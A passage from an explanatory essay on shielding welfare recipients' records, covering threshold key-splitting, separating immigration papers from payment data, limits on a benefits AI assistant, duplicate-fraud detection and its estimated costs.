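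In the second arrangement, the governor controls two of the five shares and must persuade at least one of the three outsiders. Dismissing more officials won't help. If each outsider has a 20 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If four shares were required, two outsiders would have to give in, and the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

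A higher threshold makes it easier to lose the files by accident. With three of five, the agency can lose two shares and still recover the key, but with four of five it can lose only one. The governor's two holders could also stop the other three from opening the files, for example if a court wanted them opened to investigate the governor.

The outsiders who hold shares of the key can be deceived as well as pressured. In Mainz, the health office may have presented a police inquiry as an infection. Before agreeing to a request, holders would need to see the request itself and how many files it covers. They should also avoid reassembling the key, because anyone who copied it could open every file from then on. Threshold decryption lets each holder use their share separately to help unlock the files in an approved request, so the complete key never exists in one place.

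A split key suits old files and bulk exports better than daily work, since five busy people can't approve 2,000 files a day. Caseworkers would need a separate way to open current files one at a time, with a firm daily limit that the director can't change. Otherwise the director could get the files through the caseworkers' accounts.

### Records that cannot stay apart

Separating records protects the reasons for a payment much better than it protects the payee, because someone must still know whom to pay and where to send the money. A benefits office could give the payment list to a separate office that knew nothing about immigration status, but that office would still have names and bank account or card numbers, and banks have addresses. These details may be the most dangerous ones for people who are hiding from the government.

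The benefits assistant raises a different problem because it is most useful when it combines records. It can detect that a payslip contradicts an application form, or that a missing letter would settle a claim. It can do little of this if it receives only yes-or-no answers, but if the agency gives it all the papers, it can recreate the combined file that the engineers tried to avoid.

As a compromise, the agency could let the assistant read one household's papers for one task, then erase its working copy. That prevents a permanent index, but the director could run the task 400,000 times and keep the results, so the assistant would need the same outside limit as the caseworkers. Free text is also hard to separate. A rent letter may mention that the father can't work until his visa arrives, and a language model will pick that up even if the immigration papers are stored in another building.

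A new government can also order the agency to start collecting the information again. The director could cancel the certificates and add a question about immigration status to the renewal form, and a year later the agency would have asked every household. Families would know about the question before they answered it, but they could avoid it only by giving up the benefit. Separation would have protected the old papers and given people up to a year to decide what to do.

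### The cost in fraud and slower service

USDA has a reasonable argument for complete files. Samples show roughly how often a state pays the wrong amount, but they are almost useless for finding someone who claims in two states. If each state sends a random 1 per cent of its records, the chance that both samples include that person is 1 in 10,000.

States could find duplicates without pooling everyone's files. They could convert each Social Security number into a code using a shared secret, and a neutral office without that secret could compare the codes and report only the matches. This would catch people who used the same number twice but miss anyone who had two identities or hid a job, and investigators would need other records for those cases.

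The amount of fraud that goes undetected because records are kept apart is hard to estimate. In September 2025 Chesney noted that USDA had offered no evidence of significant fraud in the data it had already received. By June 2026 the Justice Department was reporting "billions of dollars per year" in overpayments and fraud in the states that had complied, and KNSI gave the federal estimate as at least $3 billion. The department's announcement did not separate fraud from overpayments, which include honest mistakes by families and caseworkers, or give the amount that states could have found with their own records.

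Suppose the benefits agency pays an average household $250 a month, or $1.2 billion a year in total. If keeping records apart hid extra fraud worth 0.5 per cent of that, the agency would lose $6 million a year, or $15 per household. Keeping records only briefly would also add work. If families spent 20 minutes each year resending their papers, they would spend about 133,000 hours in total. If staff spent ten minutes checking each set, the agency would need roughly 34 more full-time employees.

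Those drawbacks seem easier to justify for immigration papers than for income records. Immigration status changes rarely, a certificate can cover it for months, and a leaked file could lead to someone's deportation. Income changes often and accounts for much of the error that auditors look for, so hiding payslips from caseworkers would make errors harder to catch and protect people less. An agency that separated only its immigration papers would keep most of its ability to detect fraud, though its payment list would still contain the families' addresses.
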